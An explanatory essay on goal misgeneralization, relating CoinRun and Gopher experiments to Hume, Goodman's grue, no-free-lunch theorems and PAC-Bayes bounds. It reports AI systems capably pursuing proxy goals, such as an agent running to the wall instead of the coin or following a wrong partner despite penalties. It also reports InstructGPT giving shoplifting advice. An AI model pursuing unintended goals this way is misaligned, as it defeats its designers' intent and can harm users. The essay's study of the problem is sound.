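# Statistical learning theory and Bayesian induction as ways to predict how learned goals generalize

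## When a trained system keeps its skills but pursues another goal

Machine learning adjusts a system until it scores well on a set of examples. The examples never cover every situation in which people will later use the system, so a system that scores well on them may still fail in a new situation. Often it stops working. In a less obvious kind of failure, it stays skilful but uses its skill for something its designers did not intend. Researchers have called this goal misgeneralization since 2022.

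Statistical learning theory and Bayesian induction might help predict when a trained system will keep its skills but pursue another goal. Statistical learning theory is the mathematics of how far error on a sample can differ from error on the distribution the sample came from. Bayesian induction makes predictions by assigning prior probabilities to hypotheses and updating them on the data. Both theories are older than the problem and deal with learning in general rather than with goals.

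### Terms, and an invented example

The following example is an invented, simplified version of a real video game called CoinRun. Designers train an agent to control a small figure that runs and jumps through levels from left to right. In every training level, a coin lies so close to the right-hand wall that the figure can't reach the wall without touching the coin. The agent earns a reward of 1 for touching the coin and 0 otherwise.

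The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions, or into probabilities of actions. Reward is the number designers use to score what happens, and reinforcement learning is training that changes the policy to increase expected reward. Other kinds of training reduce a loss, which is a number that measures error. Flipping the sign turns a loss into a reward and vice versa, so much of what theorists prove about loss has a counterpart for reward. Reinforcement learning is more complicated, though, because the agent's actions help determine what data it gets.

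A generator produces the levels, and the training distribution gives the probability of each kind of level. Sampling is independent if the generator draws each level with the same probabilities, whatever it drew before. In the invented game, the generator always puts the coin at the wall. A level with the coin on a high ledge halfway along is therefore off-distribution, meaning that the generator never or very rarely produces it.

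The hypothesis class is the set of functions or policies from which the learner chooses. For a neural network, it contains every function the network can compute under some setting of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Two policies in the class, "go to the coin" and "go to the wall", both earn full reward on every training level. On the level with the ledge, the coin-seeking policy earns 1, while the wall-seeking policy runs past under the ledge and earns 0.

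"Go to the wall" is a proxy goal, an unintended goal that earns about the same reward in training as the intended one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal, and distinguishing otherwise. All the training levels in the coin game are non-distinguishing, and the level with the ledge is distinguishing.

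The two policies earn equal reward in training, so something else must determine which one the agent learns. One factor is inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner choose one hypothesis over others that fit the data equally well. The network's design and the training algorithm can both contribute to this bias. Chance also affects the result, because training usually starts from random parameter values.

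A prior states leanings of this sort as probabilities, one for each hypothesis before any data come in. The posterior is the set of probabilities after the data, and Bayes' rule leads from one to the other. For a hypothesis h and data D:

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D)

In words, a hypothesis gains probability to the extent that it made the observed data more likely than the hypotheses did on average.

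### The CoinRun experiment

Two papers established goal misgeneralization as a topic of its own. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, under the name "objective robustness failure". Their 2022 revision, with Lauro Langosco as first author, adopted the term "goal misgeneralization" from a paper then in preparation, *Goal Misgeneralization* by Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022). That paper extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace the underlying worry to Paul Christiano, who in 2018 distinguished "benign" failures, where an agent stops behaving capably, from "malign" ones, where it capably pursues an unintended objective.

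The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a game from the Procgen collection. A program generates the levels in Procgen games, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one route. The CoinRun agent receives only the screen's pixels. It starts at the left end, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching the coin at the far right. Koch and colleagues trained it on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Then they placed the trained agent in levels where the coin was at a random but reachable spot.

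The agent mostly ignored the coin. It avoided the obstacles as before, carried on to the end of the level, and collected the coin only when it happened to run into it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and added a control in which they made the coin invisible. The agent earned almost exactly the same reward as when the coin was visible, so it very probably collected coins in the altered levels by accident.

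Koch and colleagues also varied the training levels. They trained separate agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of levels, and tested all of them on levels where it was always placed randomly. They counted how often an agent reached the end of the level without the coin, and separately how often it died or got stuck. Agents reached the end without the coin less often as the share of random placements rose, and 2 percent was enough for a large improvement. At 2 percent, a policy that ran to the end and missed every randomly placed coin would still have collected about 98 percent of the available reward in training, so a small difference in reward did much to change what the agent learned. The result also means that the agent had been capable of learning to go to the coin all along, but the original training levels didn't reward that policy more than running to the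 end.

In the replication by Shah and colleagues, an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in it.

"Go to the end of the level" only loosely describes what the original agent had learned. Its training method produces two linked parts, a policy that picks the actions and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. Koch and colleagues compared the critic's estimates across 950 images and found them far higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. The presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it walked straight through in all 114 cases, leaving the spot that the critic rated highest. The critic fits "move to the wall" and the policy fits "move right", so one training run had produced two different proxies, neither of them the coin. In the invented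 game the wall is solid, so a whole family of policies ends up in the same place, and "go to the wall" there stands for all of them.

### Lost skill, wrong reward, wrong goal

Shah and colleagues use three conditions to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from other failures. In the new situation, the system must have the capabilities that the intended goal requires, its behaviour must not fit that goal, and its behaviour must fit some other goal. Behaviour fits a goal if an observer can view it as doing that task well, so the system need not represent the goal internally or desire it. Koch and colleagues similarly ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does.

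One of the cases in Shah and colleagues shows lost skill and a wrong goal in the same agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order in a simulated three-dimensional world, and during training it had often had a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its skill and got stuck in one spot. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it steered competently around the obstacles but kept following the partner and incurring penalties, even though its observations included the penalties. Following the partner had been a proxy for visiting the spheres correctly during training. With the wrong partner, the agent did much worse than it would have done by moving at random.

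The two failures can also call for different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans using a model of how the world responds to its actions. Improving that model should reduce incompetent behaviour. But if the agent has learned the wrong idea of what is rewarding, the same improvement may make the outcome worse, because the agent will pursue the wrong goal more competently.

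A wrongly specified reward is a separate problem, in which the designers reward something they do not want and the system delivers it. Koch and colleagues tell the two apart by how well the system scores on the reward that trained it. The score is high if the system is exploiting a bad reward and low if its goal has misgeneralized. The CoinRun agent scored poorly in the altered levels, and its reward was correct throughout because it was given only for the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both problems can occur together.

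Goal misgeneralization is harder to distinguish from lost skill than the definitions suggest. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained their own CoinRun agent and then a second system to decide moment by moment whether an expert should take over. A version that used the screen image called the expert 11.4 percent of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. A version that used only the agent's internal features called the expert 6.1 percent of the time with a coin present and 13.4 percent without one. The researchers concluded that the agent's features do not capture the coin at all. If so, it is debatable whether the agent had the skill of going to the coin and used it for something else. Shah and colleagues provisionally count a system as capable of a task if it could learn to do the task well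 with little further tuning compared with learning from scratch. An agent that can already run and jump might pass this test, depending on how quickly it could learn to detect coins.

### A case from a language model

Goal misgeneralization can occur without a game or reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten example dialogues about simple arithmetic expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and in each dialogue the computer asked the user for their values and then gave the answer. The ten dialogues serve as the training data here, although the prompt did not change the model's parameters.

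The researchers then tried sums with zero to three unknowns. With one or three, the model generally asked for the values it needed and then answered. With none, it tended to ask anyway. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and after the user replied "6", it gave the correct answer, 8. The prompt had stated that the computer gives the value once it knows all the variables. But the ten dialogues also fitted a different goal, to ask the user at least one question before answering, because each of them called for questions. The model could still do the arithmetic, so this counts as more than a breakdown in its skills.

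Cases from ordinary use are harder to classify. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store even though its developers had tuned it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Perhaps the tuning included few harmful questions, so "give an informative answer" had always worked as a proxy for the intended goal. But its raters had instructions to put helpfulness first and may have preferred such advice, in which case the reward was at fault. Both explanations fit the answer, and the researchers leave the question open.

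### The question for a theory

These cases show that goal misgeneralization can happen, but they don't provide a way to predict when it will. Shah and colleagues admit that their account "does not predict in advance" which of the goals training will yield. Koch and colleagues expect the outcome to depend mostly on inductive bias. In one of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow gem in a maze. When it was then offered a red gem and a yellow star, it almost always went to the star, even though no reward in training had favoured colour over shape.

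The question is what a system trained by a given process will pursue when the intended goal and the proxy goal require different actions. The training process covers everything the designers could in principle write down in advance, including the distribution of examples, the reward or loss, the network and the algorithm. An answer may be a probability. A good answer needs more than the training results, because these fit several incompatible goals equally well. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) investigates almost the same question experimentally.

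Statistical learning theory starts from a probability distribution that the learner does not know. According to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), this distribution governs both which cases appear and which answers are right for them, and the theory assumes nothing about its shape. The learner receives a sample and picks a hypothesis from its class. The basic method, empirical risk minimization, picks one with the smallest error on the sample. The aim is a low true error, which is the expected error on a new case from the same distribution. The theory bounds the gap between the two errors, and the bounds depend on the size of the sample and the richness of the hypothesis class. In the coin game, a case is a level, and a policy's error is the share of levels in which it misses the coin. The framework relies heavily on independent sampling. A 2026 paper under the same main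 title, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, likens independent sampling to the philosophers' assumption that nature is uniform, so that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.

Bayesian induction starts from a prior over hypotheses, often a simplicity prior, which gives more probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. Bayes' rule then updates these probabilities on the data, and a prediction about a new case averages the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf, in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), compare the hypothesis class in statistical learning theory to a prior, except that the class need not express anyone's beliefs. In the coin game, "go to the coin" and "go to the wall" both fit every training level perfectly, so the data don't change the ratio of their probabilities. Each also implies something definite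 about the level with the ledge, so the posterior gives a probability for what the agent will do there. The prior can describe the learner, assuming that training selects policies roughly as Bayes' rule would, or it can describe what an outside observer expects training to produce.

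## Why training data alone do not fix behaviour on new inputs

In the coin game, the training levels do not determine whether the agent will go to the coin or to the wall when the two are in different places. Long before neural networks existed, philosophers studied the same problem when they asked which expectations past observations can justify. Much of what they found also applies to predicting what a trained system will do.

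### Hume on induction

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume asked what justifies expecting the sun to rise tomorrow. Supposing that it won't involves no contradiction, so logic alone can't rule it out. Similarly, the bread people have eaten so far has nourished them, but it doesn't follow that other bread of the same colour and consistency will.

Hume considered two kinds of reasoning that might justify inferences from past cases to new ones. Demonstrative reasoning, as in geometry, fails because the course of nature could change without contradiction. For example, something could fall from the clouds that is like snow in every way except that it tastes of salt. Reasoning from experience fails because it already assumes that the future will resemble the past, so using it to establish that assumption would be circular.

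Hume concluded that something other than argument makes people learn from experience, but not that they should stop doing so. He also noticed in passing that people are selective about which resemblances they rely on. For example, nobody expects all eggs to taste the same, even though they look very much alike.

### Goodman's "grue"

Two centuries after Hume, the question of which past regularities people may extend into the future became central to the problem of induction. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (4th ed., 1983), based on lectures from 1953, Nelson Goodman objected that Hume had not answered it. For example, every word spoken so far in a lecture has come before its final sentence, but this gives no reason to expect that all later words will.

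Goodman's best-known example uses the invented word "grue". For some future time t, a thing is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the same observations, but they predict different colours for emeralds first examined after t.

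The definition of "grue" mentions a time, but this is not a good reason to reject it, because whether a definition mentions a time depends on which words we start with. Suppose "bleen" applies to things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", and would find green the contrived notion. Goodman's answer was that valid predictions depend on the words people have used so far to describe and anticipate the world. "Green" has a long record of use in successful predictions, while "grue" has none. This doesn't help much with an untrained network, which has no such record for either "coin" or "wall".

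"Go to the wall" is to "go to the coin" roughly as grue is to green. The training levels correspond to emeralds examined before t, and the level with the ledge corresponds to an emerald first examined after t. The two policies agree on every level the generator produces, so a million more such levels would support both equally.

The parallel is imperfect, however. Norton (2003), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, observes that Goodman's argument needs a perfect symmetry between the two pairs of words, so that any evidence for the ordinary continuation favours the grue-like one equally. Norton thinks this dependence on symmetry defeats what was new in the riddle. Whether or not he is right, a coin and a wall are not symmetrical. The coin is small and the wall is large, and a network may find one easier to detect. A theory of the learner can use such differences.

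The policy "go to the coin in levels from the training generator, and to the wall in all others" would be a closer counterpart of grue. Most people would dismiss this policy as contrived. "Go to the wall" isn't contrived, so a general preference for natural hypotheses would not exclude it.

Goodman also asked a different question. He wanted to know which predictions about emeralds are valid, whereas someone trying to foresee goal misgeneralization needs to know which rule a particular learner has picked up, whether or not it is the right one. In one respect this is easier, because designers don't have to wait for time t. They can build a level with a ledge today and watch the agent, or add such levels to training, as Koch and colleagues did with randomly placed coins. But a new level only distinguishes policies that behave differently on it, and for any finite set of levels, there will be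 other policies that behave the same on all of them and differ elsewhere.

### Duhem, Quine and underdetermination

Underdetermination also arises when scientists test theories. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that an experiment can never refute a single hypothesis, only a whole group. In one of his examples, Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles, combined with several assumptions about the forces acting on them, implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water. The theory or at least one of the assumptions had to be false, but the experiment did not show which. Duhem thought that physicists could have built a system of optics that kept the projectiles and agreed with Foucault's result if they had considered it worthwhile.

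W. V. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to knowledge in general in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He held that people can keep any statement if they change their other beliefs drastically enough. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that this much stronger claim does not follow from Duhem's. Even if no experiment conclusively refutes an isolated hypothesis, adjusting something else may not always rescue it. Larry Laudan argued that only the innocuous versions of underdetermination are true.

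The coin game involves only a modest form of underdetermination, since a level with the coin on a ledge would tell the two policies apart. Duhem's point that experiments test hypotheses only together with background assumptions still applies to interpreting the result, because an agent that runs under the ledge may be seeking the wall or may have failed to see the coin.

### A proof by counting

The philosophical arguments show that observations can continue in more than one way. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) counts the ways for a finite problem. The result is one of the no-free-lunch theorems, and its proof takes only a few lines.

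A learner has to find a function that assigns one of k possible outputs to each of n possible inputs. There are kⁿ such functions. The learner sees the correct outputs for m of the inputs, where m is less than n. A function that fits these observations must match them on the m inputs but can give any of the k outputs on each of the others, so k^(n−m) functions fit. Fixing the output at one unseen input leaves n−m−1 inputs unconstrained, so k^(n−m−1) of these functions give that output. This number is the same for every output, so all k outputs are equally common at any unseen input among the functions that fit the data.

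In the paper's example, inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and arithmetic is modulo 19, so only the remainder after division by 19 counts. The learner observes that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to predict the output for 0. Each of the other 16 inputs could have any of 19 outputs, so 19¹⁶ functions, or about 288 quintillion, fit these observations. For each possible output for 0, exactly 19¹⁵ of those functions, or about 15 quintillion, give that output.

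Most people would guess f₁(x) = x, which gives 0. But the following function also fits:

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) (mod 19)

The added product is zero at all three observed inputs. At input 0, it equals −352, which leaves a remainder of 9, so f₂ predicts 9.

Choosing a small hypothesis class does not necessarily exclude f₂. There are 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less in this arithmetic, and 19 of them fit the three observations, one for each possible answer at 0. Of the 361 straight lines, only f₁ fits. But the class of functions x³ − 4x² + ax + b also has 361 members, and of these only f₂ fits. Statistical learning theory favours small classes because error on a sample is then a good guide to error on the distribution. These two classes are the same size, so it favours neither. The second class seems contrived because it was built from f₂, but if f₂ were the true function,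 that class would do well and the straight lines would do badly.

Preferring low-degree polynomials doesn't always help either. The function that equals 0 for whole numbers from 0 to 9 and 10 for whole numbers from 10 to 18 is easy to describe, but no straight line fits it well.

Both Bayesian and non-Bayesian learners face this problem. If a Bayesian gives all functions the same prior probability, each possible output at 0 has posterior probability 1/19, the same as before the data. A non-Bayesian learner might draw functions at random from those that fit the training data until one also passes a test on held-out inputs. That function's outputs on all other inputs will still be random.

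There are two possible responses to the level with the ledge, and half of the functions that fit the training levels give each one. This count gives every function equal weight, including vast numbers whose responses to different levels are unrelated. No real training process weights functions equally, so it doesn't follow that half of all trained agents will go to the coin.

### Learning from past problems

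One could reply that experience shows which biases work. People have solved many learning problems by preferring smooth curves or short formulas, so they have reason to use the same preferences on new problems.

Ebtekar and colleagues answer by applying the same count to whole problems instead of single inputs. Suppose there are N problems, and the learner eventually discovers the whole function for each of the first m. The answer to any one problem is one of kⁿ functions, so one can number these functions and treat each as a single output. Predicting the answer to the next problem is then a learning problem of the original kind, with problems as inputs. By the earlier proof, among the sequences of N answers that fit the first m problems, each of the kⁿ functions is equally common as the answer to the next problem.

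A toy model of evolution shows why training data alone do not fix behaviour on new inputs. Each creature in an infinite population computes a fixed function from the whole numbers 0 to 18 to the same set. Each day brings one number, and only the creatures that return it unchanged survive. The first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11. If the initial population contains all functions in equal proportion, only one in 19 of the survivors will get a new number right on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Selection works exactly like Bayes' rule, with the initial population as the prior. If simple functions were more common at the start, the survivors could do much better.

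The same applies to a researcher who has watched many networks learn proxy goals and expects the next one to do so too. The expectation may be very reasonable, but it assumes that the next training run will resemble the earlier ones in the relevant way, and Hume's argument applies to that assumption too. Ebtekar and colleagues propose starting from a bias towards short programs, which they defend with a theorem about regret.

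### Are all learning algorithms equivalent?

David Wolpert published the original no-free-lunch theorems for supervised learning in the 1990s and concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate this with an example in which someone predicts each morning for three days whether their oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only whether it was tasty on the previous days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Every method makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the last. If all histories are equally probable, every method therefore has an expected error rate of one half.

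The weak point is the assumption that all histories are equally probable. Soon after Wolpert's papers appeared, critics noted that this uniform distribution describes a world where the past carries no information about the future. All methods do equally well there because there is nothing to learn. Wolpert argued that anyone who prefers a particular algorithm has to show that the world suits it, though he didn't claim that algorithms perform equally well in practice. He added that as many non-uniform distributions favour one algorithm as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this count only repeats the uniform average at a higher level, and that Wolpert needs to justify that average but hasn't.

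They do accept the weaker claim that for any algorithm that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. A textbook theorem by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David gives one version. If a learner sees no more than half of the possible inputs, there is a task on which its expected error is above one quarter, although another learner would make no errors.

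Sterkenburg and Grünwald mainly argue that many standard algorithms need a second input besides the data. Empirical risk minimization needs a hypothesis class and Bayesian learning needs a prior, and without these they produce no answer. Such an algorithm can be justified relative to the class or prior it is given. If the class is not too complex and there is enough independently sampled data, empirical risk minimization will come close to the best hypothesis in the class, while an algorithm that maximizes error on the sample will come close to the worst. It would be strange to call the two equally justified. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* later extended this argument to the preference for simplicity.

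This is a good answer to Wolpert, but it helps little with the coin game. Both policies have zero error on the sample and on the training distribution. If the class contains both, each is a best hypothesis in the class, so an algorithm that returns either one fully meets the requirements of its model-relative justification. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also acknowledge that the model itself still needs to be justified, which leads back to Hume's problem.

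### Results without an average

Some of the difficulty remains even without Wolpert's uniform distribution. In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) proves results that need no probabilities over situations. In the simplest case, a method sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and predicts each digit before it appears. The method succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes.

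From that point on, the method's own predictions generate the sequence, so the finite string of digits before that point determines everything that follows. Since one can list all finite strings, the method succeeds on only countably many sequences. It fails on all the others, and there are uncountably many of them.

Belot also allows mistakes to continue as long as they become vanishingly rare. A method then succeeds on uncountably many sequences, but these form a meagre set, which is negligibly small in a precise topological sense. A similar result holds when computer programs must generate both the predictions and the sequence.

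No prediction method is best. Reversing all of a method's predictions gives its "evil twin", which succeeds only on sequences where the original fails. For any method, there is also another that succeeds on all the same sequences and more.

These theorems are stronger than Wolpert's in that they avoid the disputed average. They still don't show that failure is probable in practice, because a set's size doesn't determine how often its members occur. Nearly all the sequences people encounter could belong to the small set.

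### Underspecification

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman used the name "Rashomon effect" for cases where many different models fit the same data about equally well. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues (2020) studied a modern form of this effect in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

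To test for this, they trained groups of networks that differed only in the random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the initial parameter values. The tasks included image recognition, medical imaging and language processing. Networks with nearly the same held-out accuracy could differ noticeably on stress tests, such as pixelated photographs or eye scans from a type of camera not used in training.

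So the choice among functions that fit the data matters in practice, and chance can influence it. The experiments measured the networks' performance, not their goals, but if agents varied in a similar way, even a complete description of the training process would give only a probability for each goal. The networks were still far from a random draw among all functions that fit, because their shared design and training biased which ones they learned. That bias was too weak to determine their behaviour in every respect.

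### Where each framework puts its inductive bias

Statistical learning theory and Bayesian induction both require an inductive bias, but it enters them in different places. In statistical learning theory, it lies mainly in the hypothesis class and the rule for choosing between hypotheses with the same error. A class that contained "go to the coin" and excluded "go to the wall" would determine what the agent does on the ledge level. But designers who could specify such a class could already state the intended goal, and wouldn't need to rely on training to find it.

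Bayesian induction puts the bias in the prior, where it can vary in strength. For example, "go to the wall" might start out three times as probable as "go to the coin", and ordinary training levels would not change that ratio. Ebtekar and colleagues also point out that a Bayesian has to state the whole bias at the start, while a non-Bayesian researcher can supply it gradually by deciding which hypothesis to test next.

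In neural networks, the bias is hard to find in either the function class or the prior. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that their separation of algorithm and model is much more contentious in deep learning. The functions a large network can compute usually include both the intended goal and its proxies, and nobody writes down a prior over those functions. Either framework would need an accurate description of the bias that the network and its training supply to predict the agent's behaviour on the ledge level.

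## What a PAC guarantee promises, and for which inputs

Statistical learning theory can prove that a policy that does well on its training levels will very probably do well on new ones. The proof covers only new levels from the same generator, and it requires no description of the network's inductive bias beyond the richness of the hypothesis class. Its standard form is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, an idea the computer scientist Leslie Valiant formulated in 1984.

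Designers fix two numbers in advance. The accuracy ε (epsilon) is how much error they will tolerate, and δ (delta) is the probability that an unrepresentative sample spoils the result. Tom Sterkenburg gives the general definition in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*. A hypothesis class is learnable if some method, given a large enough sample, returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis whose true error is within ε of the lowest in the class. This must hold for every ε and δ above zero. The sample size may depend on the class, ε and δ, but the same size must suffice for every distribution.

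The guarantee holds for every possible distribution, but the same distribution has to supply both the sample and the cases that count towards the true error, so the guarantee does not extend to every possible level.

### A bound for a finite class

The simplest PAC guarantee assumes that the class H contains a finite number of policies, |H|. The generator draws m levels independently, and the learner returns a policy that collected the coin in all of them.

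Call a policy bad if it misses the coin in more than a share ε of the levels that the generator produces. A bad policy has a chance below 1 − ε of collecting the coin in one random level, and a chance below (1 − ε)^m of doing so in m independent levels. That is at most e^(−εm). The learner could return any policy in the class, so the proof has to deal with all the bad ones together. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, which mathematicians call the union bound. There are at most |H| bad policies, so the chance that any of them gets through training without an error is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in the class with no training errors satisfies

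true error ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m

Suppose 100 yes-or-no settings determine a policy, so the class has 2^100 members, and let δ = 0.01 and m = 10,000. Then ln|H| is about 69.3 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.6, so the bound is 73.9/10,000, or about 0.74 percent. Ten thousand levels are enough for a bound this small, even with more than 10^30 policies, because the bound grows only with the logarithm of their number. Squaring the number of policies raises it only to 1.43 percent.

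The 99 percent applies to the procedure before the generator draws any levels. As Sterkenburg points out, it is not, strictly speaking, the probability that the particular policy the learner ended up with is good.

### Both policies satisfy the bound

"Go to the coin" and "go to the wall" both have zero error on the sample and on the training distribution, so the bound applies to both if the class contains them. More levels or a smaller class would lower the 0.74 percent towards zero, but both policies would still satisfy the bound.

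Suppose the generator puts the coin on a ledge in one level out of 10,000. There is about a 37 percent chance that a sample of 10,000 levels contains no such level. In that case, "go to the wall" makes no errors in training and has a true error of 0.01 percent, far below the bound. If people then use the agent only in levels where the coin is on a ledge, it will miss every coin. The guarantee limits how often errors occur on the training distribution but not which levels they occur in, and a proxy goal's errors all occur in the levels that distinguish it from the intended goal.

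The bound is more useful when training includes enough distinguishing levels. Koch and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of the levels greatly improved what their agents learned. If "go to the wall" missed the coin in all of those levels, its true error would be 2 percent. That is above the 0.74 percent bound for 10,000 levels and the same class, so "go to the wall" would almost certainly have made errors in training. This describes the experiment only roughly, since real agents sometimes run into a coin by accident and rarely have a perfect record.

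### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

A class with real-valued parameters can contain infinitely many hypotheses, so counting them no longer works. If a hypothesis is fixed in advance, the law of large numbers implies that its error on the sample gets close to its true error as the sample grows. But the learner chooses a hypothesis after seeing the data, and if it searches through many, it may find one that has low error on this sample only by chance.

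Uniform convergence rules this out. A class has this property if, for a large enough sample, every hypothesis in the class very probably has a sample error within ε of its true error. When the errors are this close, the hypothesis with the lowest sample error also has close to the lowest true error in the class.

Whether a class has the property depends on its VC dimension, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced in 1971. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points yes or no, some hypothesis in the class gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Rules of the form "yes to every number above a" can give a single number either label, but none of them labels the smaller of two numbers yes and the larger no. Their VC dimension is therefore 1, although there are infinitely many of them. Rules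 based on the sine wave sin(αx) also have just one adjustable number, α, but their VC dimension is infinite because, for every n, they shatter some set of n points.

The fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory connects these ideas. For yes-or-no classification, a class has uniform convergence if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and these are also exactly the learnable classes. The sample size needed is roughly proportional to

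(VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

Here ε is squared because the theorem doesn't assume that any hypothesis in the class is free of errors. The theorem also applies to finite classes. Shattering d points takes at least 2^d hypotheses, so a class of 2^100 hypotheses has a VC dimension of at most 100.

The VC dimension is a property of the whole hypothesis class, so two hypotheses from the same class with the same sample error get the same bound. A VC bound therefore cannot favour the goal of reaching the coin over the goal of reaching the wall.

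### A prior inside the guarantee

PAC-Bayes bounds do treat hypotheses differently. In the derivation for a finite class, every policy had an equal share of the permitted failure probability δ. One can instead give each hypothesis h a share δ × P(h), where P is any set of weights that add up to at most 1. The rest of the derivation stays the same, and for a hypothesis with no training errors it gives

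true error ≤ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / m

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, sets out the version for hypotheses that do make errors:

true error ≤ sample error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

Strictly, this is a countable-hypothesis bound. PAC-Bayes bounds in the narrow sense apply to a probability distribution over hypotheses and include a term for how far that distribution departs from P, but Wilson sometimes uses the name for both kinds of bound.

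Although P looks like a Bayesian prior and researchers call it one, the bound holds even if P is wrong. Wilson notes that P need not give any weight to the correct hypothesis, and that the learner need not use it in training. The only requirement is to fix P without looking at the sample. A poorly chosen P makes the bound looser.

In the coin game, suppose describing "go to the wall" takes 40 bits and describing "go to the coin" takes 60, and let P(h) be 2 to the power of minus the length. With 10,000 levels and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.32 percent for the wall and 0.46 percent for the coin. The lower bound means only that the wall policy needs less data for the same guarantee. It doesn't mean that the wall policy is better, or that the agent is more likely to have learned it, since both policies have a true error of zero.

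Bayesian induction would use the same prior to predict which policy the agent has learned. The wall policy starts out about a million (2^20) times as probable as the coin policy, and training leaves that ratio unchanged. If the prior describes the learner correctly, the agent will almost certainly run under the ledge. The PAC-Bayes bound holds under any prior, but it doesn't predict what the agent will do at the ledge.

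### Why the classical bounds failed for neural networks

A bound is vacuous if it gives no new information, for example if it limits the error to 300 percent. Classical bounds for neural networks are usually vacuous. A network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. If it makes no errors on 50,000 training images, the bound for a finite class puts its true error at no more than about 44,000 percent. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes the problem largely to the huge number of parameters, and looks for tighter bounds by choosing a prompt for a language model under an informative prior.

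An experiment published in 2017 by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that tightening the arithmetic would not be enough to make these bounds useful. They trained image-recognition networks on pictures with random labels, and the networks fitted them. The same kind of network did well on new pictures when it was trained on the correct labels. A class that can fit random labels on the whole training set is too rich for the VC dimension to give a useful bound. Rademacher complexity, a related measure of how well a class can fit random noise, has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues later proposed checking whether a measure differs between real and random labels. A measure that doesn't differ cannot explain why networks generalize, because generalization is possible with real labels but not with random ones.

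Uniform convergence can fail to give a useful bound even when applied only to the networks that training tends to find, which might be a much smaller set. In 2019 Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter described cases where the trained network does well on fresh data, but one can construct from its training set another sample, just as typical of the distribution, on which the network is almost always wrong. Uniform convergence requires sample error and true error to be close on nearly all samples, and in these cases they are far apart on the constructed ones.

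PAC-Bayes bounds avoid the first of these objections because they depend on the hypothesis that training found rather than on everything the class could have fitted. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed such bounds in 2017 for networks trained on handwritten digits. Wilson reports that the bounds were non-vacuous for real labels and vacuous for random ones, so they pass the test Zhang and colleagues proposed.

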